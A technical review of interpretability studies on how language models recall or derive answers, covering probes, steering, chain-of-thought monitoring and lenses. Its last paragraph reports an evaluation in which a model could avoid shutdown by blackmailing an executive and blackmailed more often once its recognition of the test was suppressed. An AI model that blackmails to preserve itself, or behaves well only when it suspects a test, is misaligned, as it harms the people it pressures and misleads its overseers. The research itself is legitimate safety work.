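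The procedure favoured higher scores. The researchers chose the sign of the vector by task type, positive for reasoning sets and negative for memory sets, so the method requires knowing the type of question in advance. They then tried different strengths on validation questions and kept the best for the test. A random vector with a freely tuned strength would probably produce a few small gains too, but the preprint, including its appendix, reports no random-direction control to show how large they would be. The models were also limited to 200 tokens per answer, so a vector might have raised their scores merely by making them reach the answer sooner.

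A second experiment is more persuasive because it varied the reasoning vector's strength in both directions on the same questions. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details. Adding the vector raised accuracy on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic in all four models. Subtracting it lowered accuracy on GSM-Symbolic but steadily raised it on the memory part of MMLU-Pro, a pattern that general damage to the model would not produce.

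Subtracting the vector hurt performance on GSM8K itself less, and subtracting a small amount slightly improved it. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could rely on memory. That explanation fits the results, but problems with altered numbers may instead be easier to disrupt. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would also have tested this possibility.

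They also picked out 184 questions that the Llama base model had answered wrongly and on which its activations disagreed with GPT-4o's score. One question was how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. The model calculated a quarter of the original speed. When steered towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't change. Steering raised accuracy on the whole set from 0 to 21%, but accuracy started at 0 only because the researchers had selected questions the model got wrong. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that replaced its first answer with a random guess among the other nine would get 11% right.

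### What length matching leaves behind

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B to test how much of such a separation comes from length and vocabulary. The first version of the dataset contrasted MATH-500 problems with PopQA questions. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.994, so a probe could have scored well on this data by detecting length alone.

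Pairing each problem with a factual question of nearly the same length left only 20 examples, too few to test a probe. Nabi therefore added GSM8K to the reasoning side and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, to the recall side, and removed duplicates. That left 97,477 questions, from which Nabi drew 200 of each kind so that the two groups had similar numbers in every ten-token band of length. Five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, gave these results:

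| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length only | 64.8% | 0.665 |
| Word frequencies only | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Difference in means, best layer | 99.8% | 1.000 |
| Full probe on 1,024 numbers, best layer | 99.8% | 1.000 |
| Full probe, shuffled labels | 48.8% | 0.482 |

Length matching worked reasonably well, and the direction still separated the groups. The problem is that the classifier in the second row came within 0.009 of a perfect AUROC without any information about what the model does. It used TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it occurs in a prompt and how rare it is across prompts.

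Nabi argues that the activations carry more than surface vocabulary because they beat this baseline. They do in a narrow sense, but the extra information may only be about which words are related. A word-frequency classifier with 320 training prompts has to learn each word from scratch, whereas a language model's activations already place "triangle" near "polygon", so a probe can recognise mathematical vocabulary that its training prompts never used. The difference in means already had an AUROC of about 0.992 near the bottom of the network, where little computation has taken place, which also suggests that the probe relies on vocabulary. Nabi accordingly calls the direction a separator of these task groups and does not claim to have found a general reasoning axis.

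Nabi then tested a version of the model that another developer had trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. A new probe fitted to this version again reached an AUROC of 1.000, but the direction had changed. The cosine between the old and new difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The lowest value was 0.17, around the fifteenth layer.

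So a property can stay perfectly decodable while the best direction for decoding it changes. The old direction may still work on the new model, but Nabi never scored the new model's activations with it. Many directions can separate two groups that lie far apart. Even within the original model, the difference in means and the probe's direction had an average cosine of only 0.85, although both classified almost perfectly. Computing the direction separately from two halves of the same data would have shown how much sampling alone lowers the cosine.

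It is also unclear how much of the change came from GRPO. The listing for *x32/Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think* (2025), the version Nabi used, gives Qwen3-0.6B as its starting point. Nabi compares it with a "base" Qwen3-0.6B, which could mean either that release or the pretrained network before Alibaba's later training. If it means the pretrained network, the 63 degrees would also include the effects of that later training.

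One error in 400 examples is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4% on similar questions, so more questions from the same four datasets would add little. But every reasoning prompt was a mathematics problem and every recall prompt was a trivia question, so the result isn't evidence about reasoning in law or recall in mathematics. Comparing one small model with one later version of it is enough to prove that a direction can move, but not to estimate how often directions move or by how much.

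### A direction that stays fixed during training

How far directions move matters in practice because one training method, DiRL, relies on a fixed direction. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) compute this direction as a difference in means before reinforcement learning begins and keep it fixed throughout. DiRL scores each sampled answer by averaging its activations and taking the dot product with the fixed direction. It treats answers with positive scores as reasoning and the rest as memorisation. It then raises the reward for a reasoning answer that would change the model in a way other reasoning answers would not, and lowers the reward for a memorisation answer that would push the model away from the reasoning answers.

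After training with this method, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 18.3% of AIME 2025 problems on the first attempt, compared with 10.4% after ordinary GRPO and 15.6% with the best rival method. On GSM-Symbolic it solved 93%, compared with 85% for the best rival.

Xia and colleagues tested the stability of DiRL's direction, though Nabi describes it as assumed but not directly tested. They recomputed the direction during training and found it had turned by only 5.75 degrees in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 4.86 degrees in a 4-billion-parameter one. They also used the original direction to classify activations from later checkpoints, a check missing from Nabi's study. Its accuracy went from 0.926 to 0.924 in the smaller model and stayed above 0.84 in the larger one.

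The two results are compatible. Xia and colleagues measured the final layer of models they had trained themselves. They used a low learning rate and a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Nabi averaged over all layers of a model whose training history is only partly known, and found the largest change in the middle layers. DiRL's direction appears safe to use under DiRL's own training conditions. Someone who uses a middle layer, trains for longer or drops the penalty should measure the direction again.

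A more serious doubt is that the fixed direction may carry the same contrast between mathematics and general knowledge as Hong and colleagues' direction, since Xia and colleagues built it from much the same datasets. They did improve the labels by having GPT-4o divide the MATH training problems into those that need a real idea and those that need only a standard formula, with instructions not to score a problem higher just because it contained numbers. Both groups consist of mathematics problems, which makes this the fairest contrast in either study. But they pooled these problems with the other datasets instead of testing the direction on them alone.

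The cut-off between reasoning and memorisation is also questionable. As the formula stands, DiRL doesn't subtract the mean activation before scoring. In the two-number example, all four points have a positive dot product with (3, 0), so they would all count as reasoning. DiRL also takes its direction from activations at the last token of a prompt but applies it to activations averaged over an answer, which may have a different centre. On AIME 2025, it classed 60% of the trained 4-billion-parameter model's answers as reasoning and the rest as memorisation, but it is hard to believe that the model recited 40% of its answers to new competition problems. The split may still help training for other reasons. Performance fell whenever the researchers removed one part of the method, but they never replaced the direction with a random one or one that tracks length.

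### Baselines to run

A length baseline is easy to add. It is a classifier fitted to token counts, using the same training and test sets as the probe. It should be run separately within each category, because a pooled score can hide large differences. In the study of specious sources, length alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.81, but its AUROC was 0.49 in one domain and 0.94 in another because the prompt templates differed in length.

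Answer length also needs checking. Reasoning questions usually call for longer answers, and according to *How Much is Left?* (2026), language models linearly encode how much output remains. A probe at the last token of the prompt could pick up that estimate even if all the prompts were equally long. Including recall questions with long answers, such as a request to list the planets in order, and reasoning questions with one-word answers can separate answer length from question type.

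The minimum check for vocabulary differences is a word-frequency classifier. A probe on the lowest layer is a stricter check because it can also use the model's knowledge of related words. If either comes close to the main result, new prompts would help more than a better probe. Nabi suggests matching the groups on their word-frequency scores, though this discards more data. Another option is to write both kinds of question about the same material, as in the capitals example, which uses one list of cities for both.

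Training a probe on shuffled labels tests the pipeline for leaks between the training and test sets, such as duplicate questions. A linear probe with 1,024 inputs can usually fit any labelling of 320 examples perfectly, so its training accuracy isn't evidence of a real signal. But if it predicts shuffled labels better than chance on held-out prompts, something has leaked. The test doesn't detect even a severe length confound, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and label.

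Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, are a harder test. The researcher gives each type of word an arbitrary label and keeps it the same in training and test data, so a probe can succeed on new sentences only by recognising the words and remembering their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and it shows how far the probe's success exceeds what it could achieve by memorising. Nabi cites this work but runs only the shuffled-label test, in which there is nothing consistent to remember. For recall and reasoning, the researcher could give each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects an arbitrary label. If a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, it can identify subjects well enough that subject alone might explain its success on the real task.

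The researcher can test that possibility by leaving whole subjects, formats or source datasets out of training and testing the probe on those, rather than splitting the questions at random. The hardest version of this test reverses the usual link between numbers and reasoning. Its recall questions have numerical answers, such as the year a war ended or the atomic number of iron, and its reasoning questions are puzzles about family relations that contain no numbers. A probe that has learned to detect arithmetic will score well below 0.5 on these questions.

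## Reading the state during a chain of thought

A probe at the last token of the prompt gives one score for the whole answer, which is enough only if the model stays in one mode while it writes. Over a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, a model may recall a fact, derive something from it, and keep writing long after the answer is available inside the network. To track these changes, researchers have to choose many points in the text and take a reading at each.

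Researchers can read the state at a fixed point, such as the last token before the reasoning starts, which plays the same role in every answer. Points inside the chain are harder to compare because their activations also contain information used to predict the next token. Averaging over the whole chain reduces the effect of individual tokens, but it also hides when the state changes, which the researcher wanted to study.

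Nobody has token-by-token labels for whether a model is recalling or deriving, so researchers usually train the probe to predict the model's final answer. If the probe can do this long before the chain of thought reaches the answer, the model may not be deriving it in the remaining text. This is indirect evidence of the mode, because an answer available at the start may come from memory or from a quick calculation inside the network.

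### Attention probes

Boppana and colleagues studied two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, and a probe had to predict which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct. A linear probe that read one token at a time hardly worked. On R1, its accuracy at the best layer, averaged over all positions, was 31.85%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

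Their explanation is that a single token's activation doesn't consistently carry the final answer. Some tokens may hold it and others not, and a linear probe has to apply the same weights to all of them. An attention probe instead takes in every token so far and learns which ones to rely on. In its basic form it computes

w(t) = exp(q · h(t)) ÷ Σ exp(q · h(s))

p = softmax(W Σ w(t) h(t) + b)

where h(t) is the residual stream at token t in one layer, and both sums run over all tokens up to the point of reading. The probe learns the vector q, which gives each token a score, and the first line turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The second line takes the weighted average of the activations and uses the learned matrix W and offsets b to compute a score for each option. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

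Suppose a chain has 1,000 tokens, and one gets a score of 10 while the others get 0. That token receives about 96% of the weight, compared with 0.1% in a plain average. The probe can therefore find a few informative tokens in a long text.

Boppana and colleagues cut the training texts off at random points so that the probe would work on incomplete chains. Its accuracy on R1 was 87.98%, compared with 28.24% for the same kind of probe trained on random labels. The probe's prediction at token 500 draws on all the activations so far, which contain more information than the vector at token 500 alone. The prediction may depend mostly on an activation at token 20 or on one in the question.

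### Comparing the probe with the text

To test whether the written reasoning lagged behind the activations, Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final answer. In forced answering, they cut the chain off, inserted text that ends the reasoning and begins the answer, and read the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. They also gave the unfinished chain to a text monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to predict which option the model would choose, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

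The experiments used two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and most of its questions call for recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were often correct from the start of the chain, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three had low accuracy at the start and improved gradually.

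Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model goes on writing as if it were still working out an answer that its activations already make predictable. They don't mean that the model is deceiving anyone. Informally, performativity is the gap in accuracy between the probe (or the forced answer) and the monitor at the same point in the chain. Their numerical rate compares how fast the accuracies rise:

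performativity rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They smoothed the accuracy curves with a quadratic fit and averaged over steps of 5% of the chain. Suppose the probe's accuracy goes from 0.75 to 0.95 over a chain and the monitor's from 0.25 to 0.95. With the chain's length set to 1, the slopes are 0.20 and 0.70, so the rate is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If both had risen by 0.20, the rate would be 0, even if the monitor had been far behind throughout. A low rate means the two improve together, but it doesn't guarantee that the text reveals everything the probe can find.

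The last two columns below come from Boppana and colleagues' early-stopping test. They ended the chain of thought once the probe's confidence reached a threshold (95% for R1) and took the probe's prediction as the answer.

| Model and questions | Rate, probe against monitor | Rate, forced answer against monitor | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
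| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

R1 shows a sharp contrast between the two sets of questions, but for GPT-OSS the harder questions still have about half the rate of the easier ones, so its reasoning on the harder questions is not simply genuine. Even R1 could, on average, skip the last third of its chain on GPQA-Diamond without losing accuracy. The slopes are averages across chains, and some chains must have settled much earlier than others.

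Poor transfer is unlikely to explain the probes' slow start on GPQA-Diamond, although they were trained on MMLU-Redux and not retrained. Forced answering, which needs no training, gave nearly the same rates for R1. The comparison with the monitor is weaker, because the monitor was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, while the probe always had to choose and would be right a quarter of the time by chance. This difference accounts for some of the early gap.

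Forced answering inserts text that makes the model compute an answer on the spot. A correct answer therefore shows that the model could have answered at that point, but not that it already had an answer before the interruption.

Comparing models of different sizes supports the same conclusion as comparing questions of different difficulty. Averaged over the chain, the best probe's accuracy was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and 88% for R1 itself. Smaller models presumably have to work out more of the answers that R1 can recall. The comparison is rough because probes at most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model failed to decode the answer at all, possibly due to unstable probe training.

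The averages combine chains that differ in whether the reasoning changed the probe's prediction, as two examples from R1 show. On a history question, the probe gave one option more than 90% before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading stayed the same. On a question about what a line of Python 3 code prints, the probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 began discussing the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to the correct answer. The reasoning changed the outcome in this case even though the probe had already reached a confidence that would count as a settled answer in many studies.

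### Backtracking as a mode marker

The Python chain contains what Boppana and colleagues call an inflection point, a step where the text changes course. They had Gemini mark three kinds: backtracking ("No, that's wrong"), realisations ("I see now") and reconsiderations ("But wait"). If these phrases accompany real changes in the answer, a researcher could find periods of derivation by searching the text, without reading activations.

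Boppana and colleagues tested this on 522 of R1's chains for MMLU-Redux. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These chains had 2.0 inflection points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. Most inflection points in both groups were reconsiderations. The corresponding rates for GPT-OSS were 5.3 and 9.6.

So inflection points are about twice as common when the probe is less certain. The abstract's stronger claim, that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, is hard to reconcile with a rate of 2.0 per 100 steps in chains without such shifts. The difference in frequency could also come from the questions. Hard questions may both make the probe uncertain and lead the model to reconsider more often, without any link between a particular "wait" and a particular change inside the model.

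Evidence from within the chains is more direct but mixed. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading option, then checked the next ten steps for inflection points. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after such a change as in stretches without one. GPT-OSS reconsidered after 59% of these changes and in 35% of stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond, the pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. Other window lengths and thresholds gave noticeably different results.

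A count of inflection points can help sort whole responses by certainty, but researchers can't yet use it to find the step at which the answer changed.

### The next word or the final answer

When a model compares several candidate answers in a chain of thought, it has to write their names. Just before it writes a name, the activation must contain enough information to produce it. If that name is the final answer, a probe for the final answer can score well by detecting the next word, and the researcher may mistake this for evidence that the model decided early.

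Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities by choosing moments when the two conflict. For example, a model considering its options may be about to write "Birch" but eventually answer "Cedar". At the token before "Birch", they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the next candidate mentioned and the other to predict the final answer.

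Their main test used DecisionDepth, an artificial set of reasoning problems in which every candidate appears once in the same role, so that surface features don't reveal the answer. They selected the 353 chains from Qwen3.5-4B that ended correctly and in which a wrong candidate appeared before the right one. In each chain, they read the activation before the first wrong candidate.

The two targets need different baselines, or nulls. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right with probability 1/K, which averaged 0.186 over these problems. The next candidate is always a wrong one here, so a probe that only learned to exclude the right answer would score 1/(K − 1), or 0.234 on average. The emission gap compares what each probe achieves above its null:

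emission gap = (next-mention accuracy − its null) − (final-answer accuracy − its null)

The next-mention probe scored 0.966, 0.732 above its null, while the final-answer probe scored 0.221, only 0.035 above. Han and colleagues report a gap of 0.696 between these two margins, calculated from unrounded figures, with an interval from 0.648 to 0.744. The gap in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.575. In Qwen3.5-4B, the final-answer probe did no better at four earlier layers, so the result isn't specific to the last layer, where the network has to produce the next word.

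The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe scored 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens afterwards, the score had fallen to 0.389. Averaging over the last few tokens of a chain would make the answer look highly decodable but show little about when the model settled on it.

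Han and colleagues also checked that their probe could have found a final-answer signal. They added the right candidate's vector to the activations at full, one-tenth and one-thirtieth strength, and retrained the probe. It scored 0.975, 0.317 and 0.249, all above the 0.221 from unaltered activations, so any natural signal along the same direction must be very weak. The model could still encode the answer along another direction.

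DecisionDepth problems may also have no early answer to find. Llama 3.1 8B got 17.8% right when it had to answer directly, no better than chance, and 51.1% when it could reason first. A final-answer probe should therefore fail halfway through such a problem. The experiment shows that the next word can dominate an activation, but not that Boppana and colleagues' probes were detecting the next word on questions that R1 could answer from memory.

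A second experiment by Han and colleagues comes closer to those conditions, and the order reverses. They trained full-length attention probes on Qwen3-8B while it reasoned about MMLU questions, and tested them where the next option letter mentioned differed from the final answer. Over 467 questions, at layer 22, the next-mention probe scored 0.230 above its baseline and the final-answer probe scored 0.628 above its own. The difference (next mention minus final answer) was −0.398, with an interval from −0.459 to −0.336.

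The sizes aren't directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a chain while the next mention keeps changing. Two other checks support the final-answer reading. Before the text had mentioned any option letter, the final-answer probe was already 0.402 above its baseline. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than solving the question itself.

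Han and colleagues can't say what reversed the order, because the model, the questions, the kind of probe and the choice of tokens all changed between the experiments. They tried to test two models on the same two sets of questions, but the next-mention probes on DecisionDepth did not train reliably. They rightly did not count this failure as evidence that the information was absent.

The two papers are compatible. On multiple-choice questions that a model finds easy, the final answer can be readable well before the text gives it, and the Qwen3-8B result supports this with an independent test. Just before the model names a candidate, though, a probe may be reading that name rather than the final answer. Neither finding shows when the model decides, since an answer that is readable now may still change, as it did in the Python example. A study that probes inside a chain of thought should also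 fit a next-mention probe at the same positions and report each score against its own null.

An exploratory intervention by Han and colleagues suggests that the two kinds of information can also have separate effects. In Qwen3.5-4B, they replaced the layer-20 activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another candidate's name in the same chain. The model then wrote the other name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. They point out that the effect on the name is almost inevitable, because an activation just before a name has to carry that name. They also didn't specify in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no effect.

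### Answers available before the reasoning starts

Probing before the first written step avoids most of the next-word problem. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a statement about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers read the activation at the colon.

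The direction was the difference in means between the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". A single-token method works here because the token is always the same. The order of the options varied at random, so the direction couldn't just encode the letter A or B. On 500 new questions per task, the AUROC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and for judgements of social behaviour, 0.808 to 0.961 for sport, and only 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction. A chain of thought raised accuracy on logical deduction by about 10 points on average, as one would expect if the models worked out some of the answers while writing. But it helped almost as much on sport, where the early answer was easier to decode.

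Cox and colleagues call these answers pre-committed, but their own tests suggest that the written reasoning can still change them. When they replaced the chain with an ellipsis, the model changed its answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models rarely needed their chains. But when they inserted a chain with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms, even though the early answer was almost perfectly decodable on that task.

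To test whether the direction affects the answer, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations while the model wrote, pushing towards the wrong answer. They compared this with adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to the direction. The probe direction changed more answers in every combination, with the clearest advantage in the two largest models. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference abstract of the same work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, puts the rate of changed answers at over 50%. A model that can no longer reason and guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will also change about half its answers, so the margin over the random vectors matters more than the rate.

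In some steered chains, the model invented a fact to fit the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others it reasoned correctly and then contradicted itself, as when it stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and called the sentence "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues see the invented facts as a sign that steering left the ability to reason intact. But steering evidently did damage reasoning in many chains. When they had a language model classify a random sample of 200 steered chains, it classified 108 as containing both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

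Another limitation is that the researchers estimated the direction before the reasoning but added it at every later token, including those of the final answer. The vector could therefore have favoured "yes" or "no" at the end without altering any earlier commitment. The self-contradicting chains fit this explanation and a fixed early answer equally well. Stopping the steering just before the final phrase would distinguish the two explanations.

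The result may not extend to models trained specifically to reason. In GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronisms task, and steering had almost no effect even there. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models depend more on what they write.

### Changing a written step

Another way to test whether the written reasoning matters is to alter it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For example, if a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more in the original step, she might buy 7 in the altered one, for a total of 12.

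The model can go on to state the correct total of 8 without comment, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. It can point out the mistake and recover, or it can accept the mistake and give a wrong answer. They call a chain decorative when such changes make no difference to the answer, and load-bearing when the answer follows the altered text. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of continuations that ended in error rose with the difficulty of the questions:

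| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison has a confound, since Jia and Mu altered numbers in GSM8K but inserted false statements in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They therefore ran the missing combinations. False statements in GSM8K led to errors in 6.5% of cases, so the low figure there isn't due to the type of change. In the hard arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, altered numbers led to errors in 64.5% of cases and false statements in only 18.6%, so the type of change can matter a great deal when it directly affects the calculation. Human annotators judged that the scoring had counted some correct answers in BIG-Bench Hard as errors. In a random sample, they found error rates of 24% on BIG-Bench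 Hard, 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K, which keeps the order but narrows the differences.

Within MMLU, the error rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Global facts tests recall, yet the model often followed the false step there, while on GSM8K, where it has to derive answers, it silently bypassed 94.5% of the changes. Whether the answer depends on the chain is therefore less a matter of recall versus reasoning than of how hard the model finds the question. Bypass shows only that the model could do without the altered step. The question was still in the prompt, and the model may have worked out the value again from there.

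Training also affects how often a model follows the error. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs did so in 2.7% of its MMLU continuations, compared with 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Jia and Mu attribute this to a stronger habit of checking, although they kept only that model's longer chains.

Jia and Mu also probed Gemma's activations around the altered step to predict how the model would respond. Their first probe was 99.9% accurate, but its training labels came from a keyword rule that counted words such as "wait" and "actually" as self-correction, and some of the inserted statements contained those words. When a language model read the continuations and labeled them instead, accuracy on the same activations fell to 75.0%. A probe for silent bypass alone reached 79.4%. Its accuracy against 198 human labels was 66.7%, compared with 60.6% for calling every case a bypass.

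They then tried to control the response in 11,556 generations by adding the probe's direction for following errors at various strengths. None of the 726 steered continuations that had started as silent bypass ended in an error. Most of those that had followed the error still did, and random directions gave similar results. Pooling different mixtures of the three responses explains why an early summary showed the error rate rising from 5.3% to 30.3%. The model may still use the information the probe reads, but in a form that adding one vector doesn't affect.

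With steering along eight directions at once at the strongest setting, 14 of the 57 continuations that had followed the error no longer did (24.6%, interval 15% to 37%). Silent bypass barely changed. Eight directions chosen by another method had a smaller effect at the same strength, which suggests that the effect was more than general disturbance.

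## Searching without a labelled contrast

Every probe so far has learned from labels, so the researcher has to know the modes in advance, and the probe picks up only the difference that the labels encode, such as the arithmetic in Hong and colleagues' reasoning questions. With some behaviour, researchers have no hint of which labels to try. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and it is hard to see what labelled contrast would have led anyone to the cause.

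Other tools start from the activations and return a candidate signature, which may be a direction, a list of words, a description or a single neuron. Instead of labels, each tool relies on an assumption about what a meaningful pattern looks like, and it tends to give misleading results when that assumption is false.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, assumes that an activation is the sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary, whose items researchers call features, by compressing activations and rebuilding them:

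f(i) = ReLU(e(i) · h + b(i))

ĥ = c + Σ f(i) d(i)

Here h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. The direction e(i) determines when feature i fires, d(i) is what it adds to the reconstruction, b(i) and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping nearly all the f(i) at zero, for instance by penalising their sum.

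The output is a short list of active features for each token. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and describe what they share. Someone looking for modes can compare the features active in two stretches of the same answer without first deciding what distinguishes them. For modes that last through a whole reply, Der, Kamath and Thompson present early work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) on SAEs trained on activations averaged over a conversational turn.

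The search misses anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated this loss by putting the reconstructed activations back into the model. With one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda broadly agreed but noted that converting the loss into compute is hard to do well.

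The dictionary can also divide concepts in unhelpful ways. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one broad feature into several narrow ones. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broad one should cover. A feature for factual recall might then not fire on capital cities because a feature for capitals fires instead, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the recall feature had exceptions. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner Research Round Up* (2026) mentions a new theory by William Dorrell that explains both faults, so they may result from the method more than from careless training.

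### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, assumes that the important contents of an activation are things the model could put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic. For each layer it asks how a small change to the residual stream would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that holds these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers. The lens averages it over positions and over a thousand varied prompts:

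J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J(l) h))

W is the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before that step. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

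Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the activation at a middle layer is (1, 2). On average, raising the first number by 1 raises the first final number by 1, and raising the second number by 1 raises the first final number by 2 and the second final number by 1. The lens therefore turns (1, 2) into (1 + 2 × 2, 2), or (5, 2). If W scores "spider" by the first number and "ant" by the second, "spider" ranks first. The logit lens, an older tool, skips the Jacobian and applies W directly to (1, 2), which ranks "ant" first. The two tools give very similar results in the last few layers but different results in earlier ones.

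Each word also gets its own direction in the layer, its J-lens vector, so researchers can change an activation as well as read it. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never names the animal, but "spider" appears in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider component for the ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the answer changed to match the swap in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

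In a test that bears directly on probes, the researchers used difference in means, without the J-lens, to find a direction for the hidden concept for 90 prompts. They then split it into a part made of a few J-lens vectors, which carried about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they also held the word components at their original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 6% of trials. Most of a direction that decodes a concept well may therefore have little effect on the answer.

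Even when the lens shows a word clearly, the model may not be using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages that the text never named, then swapped the vector for one language with the vector for another, such as Spanish with French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks, so only the intervention could show which task depended on it.

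Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, apart from those for words the model was about to output, divided whole benchmarks in a similar way. Scores on MMLU and sentiment classification hardly changed, while scores on translation, the two-step prompts and TriviaQA fell well below those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. This isn't a division between recall and reasoning, since MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge. One difference is that the model chooses from given answers on MMLU but has to produce its own on TriviaQA. Scores on grade-school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps held information that the activations no longer could.

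The lens can also reveal a state that researchers weren't looking for. In a test scenario where an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading. When the researchers removed these and related words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test had evidently contributed to the model's good behaviour, although the model still didn't attempt blackmail in the great majority of cases.

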